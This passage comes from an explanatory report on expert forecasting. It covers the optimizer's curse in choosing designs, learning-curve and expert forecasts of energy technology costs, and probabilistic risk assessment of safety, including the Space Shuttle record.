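Shared errors can also make the choice worse when one estimate is more biased than the other. Suppose design B, the more expensive one, is also more novel, so its estimate is too low by an extra factor of 1.5. On average, B will then look cheaper than A. With s at 0.5 and unrelated errors, the engineer picks the right design 42% of the time. If r is 0.8, this falls to 33%, because the random errors mostly cancel and so correct the bias by luck less often. More careful estimating has the same effect if it reduces the random errors but not the bias.

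Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) point out in *Optimism bias in project appraisal* that adding the same percentage to every estimate leaves the order of the options unchanged. It can still help the owner set a realistic total budget. To improve the choice, the percentage has to differ between classes of project, which requires knowing in advance how biased the estimates for each class are.

### The optimizer's curse

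When an owner chooses the design with the lowest cost estimate, that estimate tends to be too low, even if the estimating method is unbiased. Suppose three designs have the same true cost, and engineers estimate each one with independent errors that average zero. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the winner among three such options will, on average, look better than it is by about 0.85 standard deviations of the estimating error. They worked with the highest value, but the arithmetic is the same for the lowest cost. If the standard deviation is 0.5 on a natural-log scale, the chosen design would typically cost about one and a half times its estimate.

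Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that also applies to costs. The owner picks the design with the lowest estimate, so the winning estimate can't be higher than the estimate for the design that is really cheapest. An unbiased estimate for the cheapest design equals its true cost on average, and that true cost can't be higher than the true cost of the design the owner picked. On average, therefore, the winning estimate is no higher than the winner's true cost.

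The disappointment grows with the number of options, from 0.56 standard deviations with two to 1.54 with ten. An owner who invites more proposals may well find a better design, but should trust the winning estimate less. Shared errors reduce the effect. In Smith and Winkler's example, all the plans for developing an oil field depend on the same estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is wrong, all the plans look better or worse together, and none wins because of the error.

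If three designs are equally good, the owner loses nothing by the choice and is only disappointed by the result. The owner can choose wrongly only when the true values differ. If each option is one standard deviation better than the next, the owner picks the best of the three 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations. If the gap is two standard deviations, the figures are 92% and 0.21. The disappointment figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction of an error in their original simulation. Their 2006 article gave 0.22 and 0.05, which made the curse look much milder than it is.

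The curse also bears on Flyvbjerg and his co-authors' 2002 argument that honest errors would fall on both sides of the true cost. Eliasson and Fosgerau replied that honest errors can produce systematic overruns, because the records contain only projects selected partly for their low estimates. They took 461 proposed Swedish road and rail projects, treated the listed costs and benefits as true, added unbiased random errors and selected the 100 projects with the highest apparent benefit-cost ratios. The selected projects had an average cost overrun of about 15% when the errors had a standard deviation of 0.3, and about 30% when it was 0.5.

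Eliasson and Fosgerau said they had refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, since promoters may still misrepresent costs. Selection could plausibly explain an average overrun like the 15% for roads, but it is much less likely to explain the 120% for nuclear power, unless the random errors were far larger than any in the simulation.

Flyvbjerg has also claimed that the projects that look best on paper turn out worst in reality, a claim that *Forecast errors and welfare conclusions based on the Flyvbjerg database* discusses. Random errors alone would not do this; some projects would have to be much more underestimated than others. In Eliasson and Fosgerau's simulation, the selected projects still had much higher benefit-cost ratios on average than projects picked at random, even when the errors were large. Asplund and Eliasson (2016), in *Does uncertainty make cost-benefit analyses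 pointless?*, ran similar simulations on Swedish and Norwegian national plans and found the selection "surprisingly insensitive" to uncertainty. Errors in construction cost and traffic demand worsened the selection most.

These results are more encouraging than the 64% for designs A and B, mainly because the task was easier. National plans contain both excellent and poor projects, so the true gaps are often large, and a planner who picks 100 projects can make some mistakes near the cut-off without doing much harm. Someone choosing between two designs for one crossing has only one chance to get it right, and the gap is often small. A wrong choice between designs of similar cost at least wastes little money. With s at 0.5 and unrelated errors, wrong choices add an average of about 4% of the cheaper design's cost if the true cost ratio is 1.1, and about 16% if it is 2.0, even though mistakes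 are much rarer at the larger gap.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with what was known beforehand. In the simplest version, the analyst moves each log estimate towards the average for comparable designs, which statisticians call shrinkage. The estimate keeps a weight of

(true spread)² ÷ ((true spread)² + s²),

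where the true spread is the standard deviation of the real log costs of comparable designs. The average gets the rest of the weight. The noisier the estimate, the further it moves.

Suppose the true spread is 0.3 and s is 0.5. Each estimate then gets a weight of only 26%. If the estimates for two designs differ by 30%, the best guess at the real difference is about 7%, and if the errors are unrelated, the design with the lower estimate has a 58% chance of being cheaper. The earlier figure of 64% applied to a *true* difference of 30%, which an owner never sees. Estimated differences tend to be larger than true ones because the errors spread the estimates out.

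In this example, shrinkage corrects the level of the estimates but doesn't change their order, because both move by the same proportion. The order can change when one estimate is much less certain than the other. Suppose comparable designs typically cost €200 million, and the true spread is again 0.3.

| Design | Estimate | s | Weight on the estimate | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | €100 million | 0.9 | 10% | €187 million |
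| Familiar | €120 million | 0.3 | 50% | €155 million |

The familiar design is now the better choice, even if the ambitious design's engineers were unbiased, because the low estimate for the ambitious design was weak evidence. A reader commenting on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* made the same point with ten boxes of gold coins. One box had a reliable label of 50. The other nine each held 45 coins, but their labels had large random errors, and the highest label was 60.

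The method requires the average cost of comparable designs, how much their true costs vary, and the likely size of the error in each estimate. Ben-Haim objects that analysts often have no good source for these distributions. Marshall and Meckling had proposed a partial answer in 1962, suggesting that estimators give an estimated bias and typical error with every figure. An organisation can do that only if it keeps its old estimates and compares them with the results.

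Choosing the comparison group is the hardest part. If ambitious designs tend to be cheaper than familiar ones, pulling their cost estimates towards an average shared by both makes the owner reject real breakthroughs. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) reduces the danger of a badly chosen average by setting the amount of shrinkage separately for each option, and reports less bias than existing methods in tests at Meta. But Meta runs many online experiments, while the owner of a sea crossing may find only a handful of comparable projects in the world.

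### When a ranking deserves trust

Cost estimates can all be wrong and still rank designs reliably, as long as the designs are about equally novel and their engineering is equally far along. Merrow and colleagues found that, for chemical plants, estimates made during research covered an average of 49% of the final cost, while those made after engineering was complete covered 93%. At those averages, a process still in research would look 47% cheaper than an equally expensive one with finished engineering. Unequal novelty can lead to the wrong choice when the newer design looks cheaper, because its expected overrun is larger. If the newer design already looks more expensive, that overrun makes the ranking more likely to be right.

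The estimates should also share as many sources of error as possible, because shared errors tend to cancel when the designs are compared. One team can price both designs for the same site, with the same wages, steel prices and completion date. When separate teams use separate assumptions, much less of the error cancels.

The estimators' incentives also have to be equal for the ranking to hold. If two contractors both lower their bids by 30%, the cheaper option still looks cheaper. But a buyer who compares a contractor's paper design with an aircraft already on commercial sale may choose wrongly, because only the design's price is an estimate meant to win the contract.

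Finally, the true gap must be large compared with the errors that remain after cancellation. For the Fehmarnbelt crossing, suppose that s was 0.3 and r was 0.9, which is generous, and that the estimated gaps were the true ones. Estimators would then have had a 54% chance of correctly ranking the immersed tunnel and the bridge, whose construction costs differed by 1.4%, and a 95% chance of correctly ranking the immersed tunnel and the bored tunnel, whose costs differed by 25%. The bored tunnel was also more novel than the immersed tunnel, because it needed boring machines that nobody had designed, so unequal bias would probably have widened the gap between them.

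## How well experts predict falling technology costs

Experts usually underestimate the cost of a single large project. But when manufacturers make the same product again and again, its unit cost often falls, and experts have tended to overestimate what it will be. For example, they expected solar panels and wind turbines to stay much more expensive than they did. Someone choosing between energy technologies for the 2030s may therefore be comparing one forecast that is too low with another that is too high, which makes them more likely to rank the technologies wrongly than if both forecasts erred in the same direction.

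### Two ways to extrapolate a falling cost

The simplest forecasts assume that a past decline will continue. An experience curve, also called Wright's law after a 1936 study of aircraft manufacture, ties the decline to cumulative production, the total amount of a product ever made:

cost = C × (x ÷ X)^(−b).

C is the cost when cumulative production was X, x is cumulative production at the later date, and b determines how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by the same percentage, called the learning rate, which equals 1 − 2^(−b).

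Suppose a battery costs €100 after factories have made 1,000, and the learning rate is 20%, which makes b about 0.32. The battery will cost €80 after 2,000 units, €64 after 4,000 and €51 after 8,000. The first doubling takes another 1,000 batteries and the third takes another 4,000. A young technology can therefore get cheaper quickly, but the same percentage fall takes much more production once the technology is mature.

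The rival method assumes that the cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Energy researchers call it Moore's law, after the steady improvement of computer chips. If cumulative production doubles every three years, a 20% learning rate means that the cost falls by 7.2% a year, and both methods give the same forecast. The forecasts differ when production growth speeds up or slows down. If doubling begins to take six years, Wright's law predicts a fall of 36% over the next twelve years, but Moore's law still predicts 59%.

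*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013) tested six formulas for predicting technology costs on 62 technologies, using earlier data to forecast later costs. Wright's law did best. Moore's law came close, mainly because production tended to grow exponentially. The paper also extrapolated the cost of electricity from home solar systems to 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030, with expected error ranges of 3 to 12 cents and 0.4 to 11 cents. Coal power cost about 5 cents at the time of the paper. If the errors follow a normal distribution and coal stays at 5 cents, solar power has only about a two-in-three chance of being cheaper in 2030, even though its central forecast is 60% lower. The solar figures also exclude storage.

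Wright's law requires a learning rate, and published rates vary widely. *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?* (Gambhir, Green and colleagues, 2021) reproduces these estimates from an earlier review.

| Technology | Studies | Range of learning rates | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 13 | 10% to 47% | 23% |
| Onshore wind | 12 | −11% to 32% | 12% |
| Offshore wind | 2 | 5% to 19% | 12% |
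| Gas (combined cycle) | 5 | −11% to 34% | 14% |

A negative rate means that costs rose as production grew. The choice of rate strongly affects the forecast. After five doublings of cumulative production, a solar panel would still cost 59% of its original price at a 10% learning rate, but only 4% at 47%. Gambhir and colleagues also point out that researchers often have data only on prices, which include changing profit margins, and that falling costs also increase sales, so cause and effect may run in both directions.

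### Six technologies checked against 2019

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares two sets of forecasts for six technologies with the costs observed in 2019. One set came from past expert elicitations, and the other was what four versions of Wright's and Moore's laws would have predicted in various past years. No forecast looked more than ten years ahead. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists the six technologies as nuclear electricity, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen.

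The experts and the formulas both gave 90% ranges, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The formulas' ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' did. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the formulas' medians were also closer to the observed cost for five of the six technologies. Both methods usually overestimated costs, with medians above the actual cost in five cases out of six.

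Experts may have done worse partly because their ranges were narrower. Meng and colleagues also produced forecasts for 2030, in which the experts' ranges were generally narrower than those from the formulas. But the width of the ranges can't explain why the formulas' medians were closer to the actual costs.

Six technologies are a small sample. If a method had no bias and the six results were independent, at least five median forecasts would be too high about 11% of the time. The results also weren't independent, because the same climate policies and markets affected all six technologies. The paper suggests that these shared changes explain why costs fell faster than both experts and past trends implied, and it warns against concluding that formulas beat experts in general. Extrapolation may also be impossible for a new technology with no cost history.

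Experts may also predict smaller cost falls than they expect because they fear ridicule. Gambhir told Quartz that they "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall within ten years, even though the cost of solar power has fallen that much in that time. If he is right, experts' private expectations may have been less pessimistic and more accurate than their public forecasts.

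### What wind experts expected in 2015

In 2015 a team led by Ryan Wiser of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, surveyed 163 wind experts. The experts estimated the levelized cost of wind power, the price per unit of electricity that would cover a project's construction, operation, financing and taxes over its life. Each gave a median for 2020, 2030 and 2050, along with a low and a high case. They thought there was only a 10% chance that the actual cost would fall below the low case.

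Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021), in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, checked these forecasts after five years. Between 2014 and 2019, the cost of onshore wind fell by 28% to 36%, depending on the source, and that of offshore wind by 28% to 49%. Both falls were far larger than the typical expert had predicted, even in the low-cost scenario.

The 163 experts all forecast the same two outcomes, and mostly the same events drove both, so their errors count as roughly one large miss. Wiser and colleagues caution that five years is early to judge forecasts that run to 2050.

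Several factors probably explain why wind power costs fell faster than the experts predicted. Cheaper finance and materials, which the experts had been told to ignore, explained only a small part of the gap for onshore wind, perhaps 5% of its cost. Many governments had also begun to award contracts by auction, which put pressure on prices. The experts had correctly named turbine size as the most important source of savings, but turbines grew faster than they expected. Of the growth they predicted for the typical turbine between 2014 and 2030, 44% to 48% happened in the first five years.

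Extrapolation would also have underestimated how fast onshore wind costs fell. The long-run learning rate for onshore wind was 10% to 20%, consistent with the experts' medians, but the actual rate between 2014 and 2019 was 35% to 46%. For offshore wind, extrapolation would probably have been less accurate than the experts. Costs had risen between 2000 and 2014, so a trend line would have continued upwards, while the experts correctly predicted that the trend would reverse.

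Wiser and colleagues find no reason to think expert elicitation is less accurate than other methods for wind. This seems hard to reconcile with the comparison by Meng and colleagues, which included both onshore and offshore wind. But a formula can be more accurate on average across six technologies and still miss a sudden acceleration in one technology's cost decline. The formula's wider ranges also help only if forecasters report them, and many published projections show a single line.

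For offshore wind, the more accurate cost forecasts tended to come from a small group whom the researchers had identified beforehand as leading experts. For onshore wind, they tended to come from people who knew whole wind systems or markets rather than single components, and from those familiar with several regions. The type of organisation an expert worked for made no measurable difference.

The best forecasters had also been more optimistic and had left a wider gap between their low and median cases. This is weak evidence that optimists forecast better, because when costs fall faster than almost everyone expects, the most optimistic people score well whether they had insight or were just optimistic by temperament. The advantage of the group chosen in advance is more informative, although only 22 of its members took part.

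### The 2020 survey and the trouble offshore

Wiser and colleagues repeated the survey in 2020 with 140 experts. In 2015 they had supplied a default figure for the current cost, which most experts accepted and which may have anchored their answers. This time every expert had to give their own figure.

| | Onshore wind | Offshore wind on fixed foundations |
|---|---|---|
| Actual learning rate, 2014–2019 | 35–46% | 14–33% |
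| Learning rate implied by the 2020 medians, to 2035 | 13% | 14% |
| Expected cost in 2050, compared with the 2015 survey | 43% lower | 54% lower |

The experts in 2020 predicted percentage declines similar to those predicted in 2015, but from a much lower starting cost. In effect, they expected costs to return to their old, slower rate of decline after the recent fall. They may have been repeating the earlier mistake, or they may have sensibly judged that five exceptional years would not last.

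Some costs soon rose instead of falling. The Clean Air Task Force (2023), an environmental group, pointed to failed procurements and cancelled offshore wind projects in the UK and the United States, and to moderate cost increases for solar and onshore wind. It blamed the offshore failures on rigid reliance on particular forecasts. The experts' high-cost case had allowed for slow declines or even increases, but a developer who planned around the median forecast would have expected costs only to fall.

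Despite these setbacks, the experts may still have answered their question well. Wiser and colleagues had asked them to assume unchanged materials prices and economic conditions, but interest rates and steel prices later rose sharply. A fair score would have to remove those effects. But the people who used the forecasts had to pay the actual interest rates, so even a correct answer to the survey could have misled them about the cost of a wind farm.

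Experts in the same survey expected onshore wind to remain cheaper than offshore, and fixed foundations to remain cheaper on average than floating ones, with both gaps narrowing. Higher offshore costs cast doubt on the narrowing but make it more likely that onshore wind will remain cheaper than offshore.

The choice of foundation depends on the site, so the experts also estimated the water depth beyond which floating turbines become the cheaper design. They put it at more than 80 m in 2019 and expected it to fall to about 60 m by 2035. This forecast is more useful for comparing the designs than two separate cost curves, because a developer who knows a site's depth can see which design the experts favour there.

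### Projections that were still too high

Forecasters underestimated for years how fast solar costs would fall. Altiorem's *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* describes projections made between 2010 and 2020 with integrated assessment models, which are computer models that combine energy, the economy and climate. The projections had solar costs falling by 2.6% a year, but costs actually fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, those rates compound to declines of 23% and 80%, so solar power would end up costing about a quarter of the projected figure. Many of these models also included floor costs, limits below which a technology's cost could not fall, and actual costs repeatedly fell below them.

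More recent projections still underestimate some cost declines. *Clean technology cost projections* (Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, 2025) compiles more than 33,000 data points from 114 studies of solar, wind, batteries and hydrogen. It cites recent research finding that many projections remain too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries. pv magazine's *US studies show 2050 cost forecasts for solar, wind and batteries* reports a comparison of 40 studies and 150 scenarios. A few tracked the fall in the price of large solar plants from 2020 to 2022, but none predicted the sharp drop that followed when the price of polysilicon, the raw material of most panels, collapsed.

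Solar prices rose in early 2021 because polysilicon had recently become much more expensive. A price forecast that looked too low in 2021 could look far too high a few years later. Comparisons with a single year's price partly reflect the market for raw materials, so a long run of errors in the same direction is stronger evidence of poor forecasting than one bad year.

The choice of technologies to study also makes forecasters look more pessimistic than they are. Researchers have studied solar power, wind and batteries intensively because these became cheap and important. Technologies that were expected to become much cheaper but then disappeared have no long price record to compare with the forecasts. The dataset of Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues excludes nuclear power, the best-known case of experts being too optimistic about costs, partly because comparable projections are scarce.

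### Solar panels: the right leader at the wrong price

Solar panels come in many designs, so surveys of expert forecasts can test how well experts rank the designs by cost, as well as how well they predict each design's cost. Most panels use crystalline silicon. Thin-film panels use a thin layer of another material, such as cadmium telluride, and researchers have worked for decades on more exotic designs that might be even cheaper.

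Curtright, Morgan and Keith (2008), of Carnegie Mellon University, asked 18 experts about 26 current and emerging solar technologies. Only seven saw a better-than-even chance that any of them would cost as little as $0.30 per watt by 2030. Silicon panels were selling for less than that by about 2019. In *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) compared seven other experts' later forecasts of 2030 costs with the 2019 price and found them similarly pessimistic.

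A later survey is a clearer test of whether experts can rank technologies. Lam, Branstetter and Azevedo (2018) asked experts on China's solar industry about the cost, efficiency and commercial prospects of 17 silicon and non-silicon technologies in 2030. The experts expected silicon to remain the main choice for large-scale electricity generation, with production costs as low as $0.24 per watt. Silicon still dominates the market, so their ranking has been right so far. But panels were already selling for less than $0.24 per watt in 2020, and for roughly $0.10 by 2024.

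These experts correctly picked the leading technology but made a large error about its price. They deserve only modest credit for the ranking, because silicon already had most of the market in 2018 and anyone who assumed no change would have picked it too. Silicon's lead also tends to reinforce itself. Its makers have far more cumulative production and far more revenue to spend on improvements, so a rival design has to catch up with a technology that keeps improving. Correctly predicting that a newcomer will overtake the leader is harder and would be much better evidence of skill.

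### When a newcomer overtakes

Whether a new technology becomes cheaper than a mature rival depends on its learning rate and on how much of it people buy. Suppose the new technology costs twice as much as the rival, whose cost stays constant. At a learning rate of 20%, its cumulative production has to grow 8.6-fold before the costs are equal. At 25% it has to grow 5.3-fold, and at 15% about 19-fold. An expert whose estimate of the learning rate is off by five percentage points may therefore be right that the new technology will become cheaper but wrong about the date by many years. It will never become cheaper if people stop buying it before production has grown enough.

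Costs are harder to predict further into the future, but it can become easier to predict which of two technologies will be cheaper. *Levelized cost-based learning analysis of utility-scale wind and solar* uses a forecasting method in which errors accumulate, so a projection for twenty years ahead is much less certain than one for next year. In the simplest version, random shocks affect each cost every year, and the typical error grows with the square root of time. The gap between two steady trends grows faster, in proportion to time.

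It can be easier to predict which of two technologies will be cheaper in the distant future than in the near future, even though each one's cost becomes harder to predict. Suppose two technologies cost the same today, but one is getting cheaper by about five percentage points more each year, and each is subject to independent cost shocks of about 10% a year. The faster one has a 64% chance of being cheaper after one year and a 92% chance after sixteen, although the typical error in each cost forecast grows from 10% to about 40%. This holds only if the trends last. An error in the assumed trend grows in direct proportion to time, as the expected cost gap does, and a trend can change suddenly, as it did for onshore wind.

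Forecast errors are more likely to put technologies in the wrong cost order when they run in opposite directions. Gambhir and colleagues found that, in the decade before their review, forecasters had overestimated how much nuclear costs would fall and underestimated how much offshore wind costs would fall. Suppose nuclear power costs €80 per megawatt-hour and offshore wind €120, and experts expect both to fall by 10%. If nuclear instead rises by 20% and offshore wind falls by 40%, nuclear will cost €96 and offshore wind €72, reversing their order. The 2015 forecasts for onshore and offshore wind were both too high, which affected their order much less.

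Meng and colleagues' forecasts for 2030 suggest where such reversals are most likely. Compared with the experts, the formulas based on past trends gave lower costs for more modular technologies, which factories produce in many small identical units, and higher costs for less modular ones. If those trends continue, experts will tend to rank large, custom-built technologies too favourably against mass-produced ones. Overruns on individual projects follow the same pattern, with the smallest at solar farms and large ones at nuclear plants. Some analysts now ask experts to rate a technology's complexity and need for customisation instead of its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes this approach as more reliable.

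### How the learning model can decide the winner

Forecasters who use a formula must still judge which production counts as experience. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) shows how much this judgement matters, using two types of electrolyser, the machines that make hydrogen from water. Alkaline electrolysers use a liquid electrolyte and cheap metals such as nickel. Proton exchange membrane (PEM) electrolysers need platinum and iridium, which factories apply to a membrane in very thin layers.

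An analyst can put PEM and alkaline electrolyzers on one experience curve, assuming that improvements in either type help the other, or give each type its own curve. Atouife and Jenkins applied a 20% learning rate in both cases and assumed equal deployment of Western and Chinese versions of each type. PEM stacks, the core of the electrolyzer, remained more expensive than Western alkaline stacks throughout when the two types shared a curve, but eventually became cheaper when each had its own.

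The reversal comes from the starting capacity used to count doublings. The world already had about 24 gigawatts of electrolysers, almost all of them alkaline machines in the chlorine industry. Suppose 1 gigawatt was PEM, and that PEM capacity grows to 32 gigawatts while alkaline capacity grows from 23 to 46. On separate curves, PEM goes through five doublings and its cost falls by 67%, while alkaline goes through one and its cost falls by 20%. PEM could start at up to 2.4 times the cost of alkaline and still end up cheaper. On a shared curve, total capacity grows from 24 to 78 gigawatts and both costs fall by 32%. The ratio between them stays the same, so an analyst who chooses a shared curve has already assumed that whichever technology is cheaper at the start will remain cheaper.

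Atouife and Jenkins think that some knowledge passes between the two types, but probably not all of it, because the materials and manufacturing differ so much. Trade barriers could split the curves further, into Western and Chinese versions. Chinese alkaline stacks are already much cheaper than Western ones, and if buyers choose them for that reason, Chinese makers will gain still more experience.

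Stacks also account for less than half the cost of a project. Most of the money goes on supporting equipment, engineering and construction, and it is unclear whether experience with these in one country lowers costs in another. Rooftop solar suggests it often doesn't. Permits, installation and other non-hardware costs are far higher in the United States than in Germany or Australia, even though panels trade on a world market.

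The formulas also require a forecast of deployment. To forecast hydrogen costs with Wright's law, for example, an expert first has to predict how many of the announced electrolyser projects will be built. By 2024, companies had announced 520 gigawatts of projects but had taken final investment decisions on only 20 gigawatts. On a shared curve with a 20% learning rate, building all 520 gigawatts would cut stack costs by 63%, while building only the 20 gigawatts would cut them by 18%.

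### Scoring long-range forecasts

Cost forecasts can at least be compared with a number, the actual cost. Many long-range forecasts predict only that a technology will exist or come into use by a certain date, so somebody has to judge whether that happened.

Kott and Perconti (2018) rated 1990s forecasts of military technology around 2020 as 76% accurate on average. Other reviews have found much lower accuracy. Albright (2002) had experts assess 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century. The experts judged about 80% of the predictions in computing and communications correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. Albright attributed the difference to the steady fall in computing costs, which was already visible in the 1960s and gave forecasters a trend to extrapolate.

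The scorers judged different predictions by different standards, so the 76% and the figures below 50% don't show that military forecasters are better than others. If a forecast said that robots would carry supplies for infantry by 2020, for example, one scorer might count it as correct because several armies had tested such robots. Another might count it as wrong because hardly any soldiers used them, and a third might give it half a point. Vague wording helps the forecaster when the scorer is lenient. Scorers may also differ on whether a robot that arrives in 2023 counts as a near miss or a failure.

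The difficulty of the predictions matters as much as the scorer's standards. A forecaster who predicts that computers will be faster in twenty years will be right, and enough such predictions can produce a score of 76% without much skill. To measure skill, a scorer would need to know how well a simple rule, such as assuming that current trends continue, would have done on the same list.

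## How well experts predict which design will be safer

Nobody can observe a dam's chance of failing next year the way they can look up the price of a solar panel. If that chance is 1 in 10,000 each year, the dam will almost certainly last a century without failing. A dam ten times as likely to fail would still have about a 90% chance of lasting that long, so the two dams' records would probably look the same. Experts who compare the safety of designs therefore have to calculate risks that they may never be able to check.

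### Building an accident estimate from its parts

Experts usually assess a design's safety with probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the probability of an accident from the probabilities of component failures and their combinations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, uses this method alongside engineering judgement and also uses it to estimate an accident's consequences.

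*The reliability of the geotechnical enterprise* (Christian, 2007) describes the two diagrams that analysts draw. An event tree starts with an event such as an earthquake and branches forward through what might follow. The probability of each outcome is the product of the probabilities along its branch. A fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards to its possible causes. An "and" gate joins conditions that must all occur, and an "or" gate joins conditions when any one of them is enough.

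Suppose a reactor needs emergency cooling once in ten years, and either of two identical pumps can supply it. Each pump fails to start once in 100 attempts. The core overheats only if both fail, so an "and" gate multiplies the two probabilities and gives 1 in 10,000. Since cooling is needed once in ten years, the core would overheat once in 100,000 years. A rival design has a single pump that fails once in 2,000 attempts. By this calculation, the two-pump design is five times safer.

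That multiplication assumes that the pumps fail independently. Suppose instead that 5% of each pump's failures have a common cause that stops both, such as a flood in the pump room. The chance that both fail is then

0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² = 0.00059,

or about 1 in 1,700. That is six times the first estimate, and it makes the single pump slightly safer. A modest error about common causes can reverse the ranking because it affects only the design that relies on a backup.

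Human mistakes can instead make the choice of design hardly matter. Suppose both designs draw water through a valve that technicians close for maintenance and forget to reopen once in 1,000 times. The risks rise to about 1 in 630 for two pumps and 1 in 670 for one. One pump is still safer, but the owner would reduce the risk more by making sure the valve isn't left closed.

A risk assessment leaves out any failure mode that nobody listed, however likely it is. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett argue in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* that these assessments are good at finding combinations of component failures but usually poor at finding accidents in which one part damages another it wasn't meant to affect.

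According to the *2021 Terzaghi Lecture* (2023), fault trees worked well for reactors because analysts could list all the mechanical and electrical parts. They worked less well for a Japanese oil tank farm on loose sandy fill, where the danger came from earthquakes and varied soil. Engineers there used event trees, which can include judgements as well as failure statistics. Random errors in soil tests partly average out over a large volume of ground, but a biased test method shifts every result the same way. This changes the estimated risk of every foundation on the site but has much less effect on how the foundations rank.

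### What a clean record proves

If a design fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be below 5%.

NASA flew the Space Shuttle 24 times without a loss before Challenger broke up in January 1986. Dividing 3 by the number of flights without a loss gives a likely upper limit on the risk per flight, so those 24 flights showed only that the risk of losing a shuttle was probably below 1 in 8. Supporting a claim of 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 flights without a loss.

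Ranking two designs takes even more trials. Engineers need about 4,700 trials of each design to tell a 1 in 100 risk from a 1 in 200 risk. That gives them an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a 5% chance of finding one where none exists. For comparison, there were 4,378 rocket launch attempts worldwide between 1957 and 1999, according to figures used by Benjamin and colleagues. Large differences take far fewer trials to detect, and about 100 of each design are enough to tell a 1 in 10 risk from a 1 in 100 risk.

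These calculations assume the risk stays constant, but engineers fix faults as they find them. Of the 19 launch systems that Benjamin and colleagues tabulated, 15 had flown at least five times. Those 15 failed in 28% of their first five launches, while the long-run failure rate for all 19 was about 7%.

Early records can favour the wrong design. The Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets, which the table groups as one family, failed in three of their first five launches but in only about 5% of the next 1,568. The Zenit rocket had no failures in its first five launches but five in the next 25. Someone who needed only one launch in the early years would still have been right to avoid Soyuz, because its builders had to work through many failures to make it reliable.

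### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

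NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 on every flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 100, it would have been 39%.

Engineers did not all agree with one another, either. For the main engines alone, Feynman collected these estimates of the risk per flight:

| Source of the estimate | Risk from the main engines |
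|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent consulting engineer | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The engines had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. Feynman guessed that at least one more unexpected problem would appear in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for 500 seconds per mission, so his own rough estimate of the risk was about 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known problems that engineers had not yet solved.

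The flight record cannot show who was right. No Shuttle was lost because of its main engines, but even at the consultant's lower figure of 1 in 100 per flight, there was a 26% chance of completing all 135 flights without such a loss. The record therefore doesn't rule out that figure, and it can't distinguish 1 in 300 from 1 in 10,000.

Feynman thought NASA had better evidence than the count of successful flights. Hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the solid rocket boosters on several earlier missions. One ring had eroded to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had not expected any erosion at all, so the erosion was a sign that nobody understood the joint. On 28 January 1986 a booster joint failed and destroyed Challenger.

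Formal risk estimates also varied widely. Benjamin and colleagues list these:

| Estimate | Chance of losing the crew, per flight |
|---|---|
| J. H. Wiggins Co., 1982, from engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Weatherwax, 1983, with more use of failure data | about 1 in 35 |
| NASA's partial assessment, 1995 | 1 in 131 |
| Unpublished analysis, 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| Full assessments, 2003–2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

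The 1983 estimate, based on the failure record, was much closer to the space shuttle's eventual loss rate of 1 in 68 than the 1982 estimate, which was based on judgement. An unpublished 1998 estimate was the most optimistic of the later ones, and Columbia broke up less than five years after it was made.

NASA later used its newest model to estimate the risk of earlier Shuttle flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk had fallen in steps, by almost tenfold over thirty years. It hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the main dangers. The large improvements came after the two accidents had exposed those dangers. Changes made for reasons other than safety could also raise the risk. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam insulation, for example, more debris hit the spacecraft, and the estimated risk rose by about 80%.

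According to a newspaper account relayed in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011), the analysis put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for the next 16 and 1 in 90 by the end. Benjamin and colleagues reproduce a version that gives 1 in 12 for the first flight. In either version, even the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was about ten times too optimistic for the first flight.

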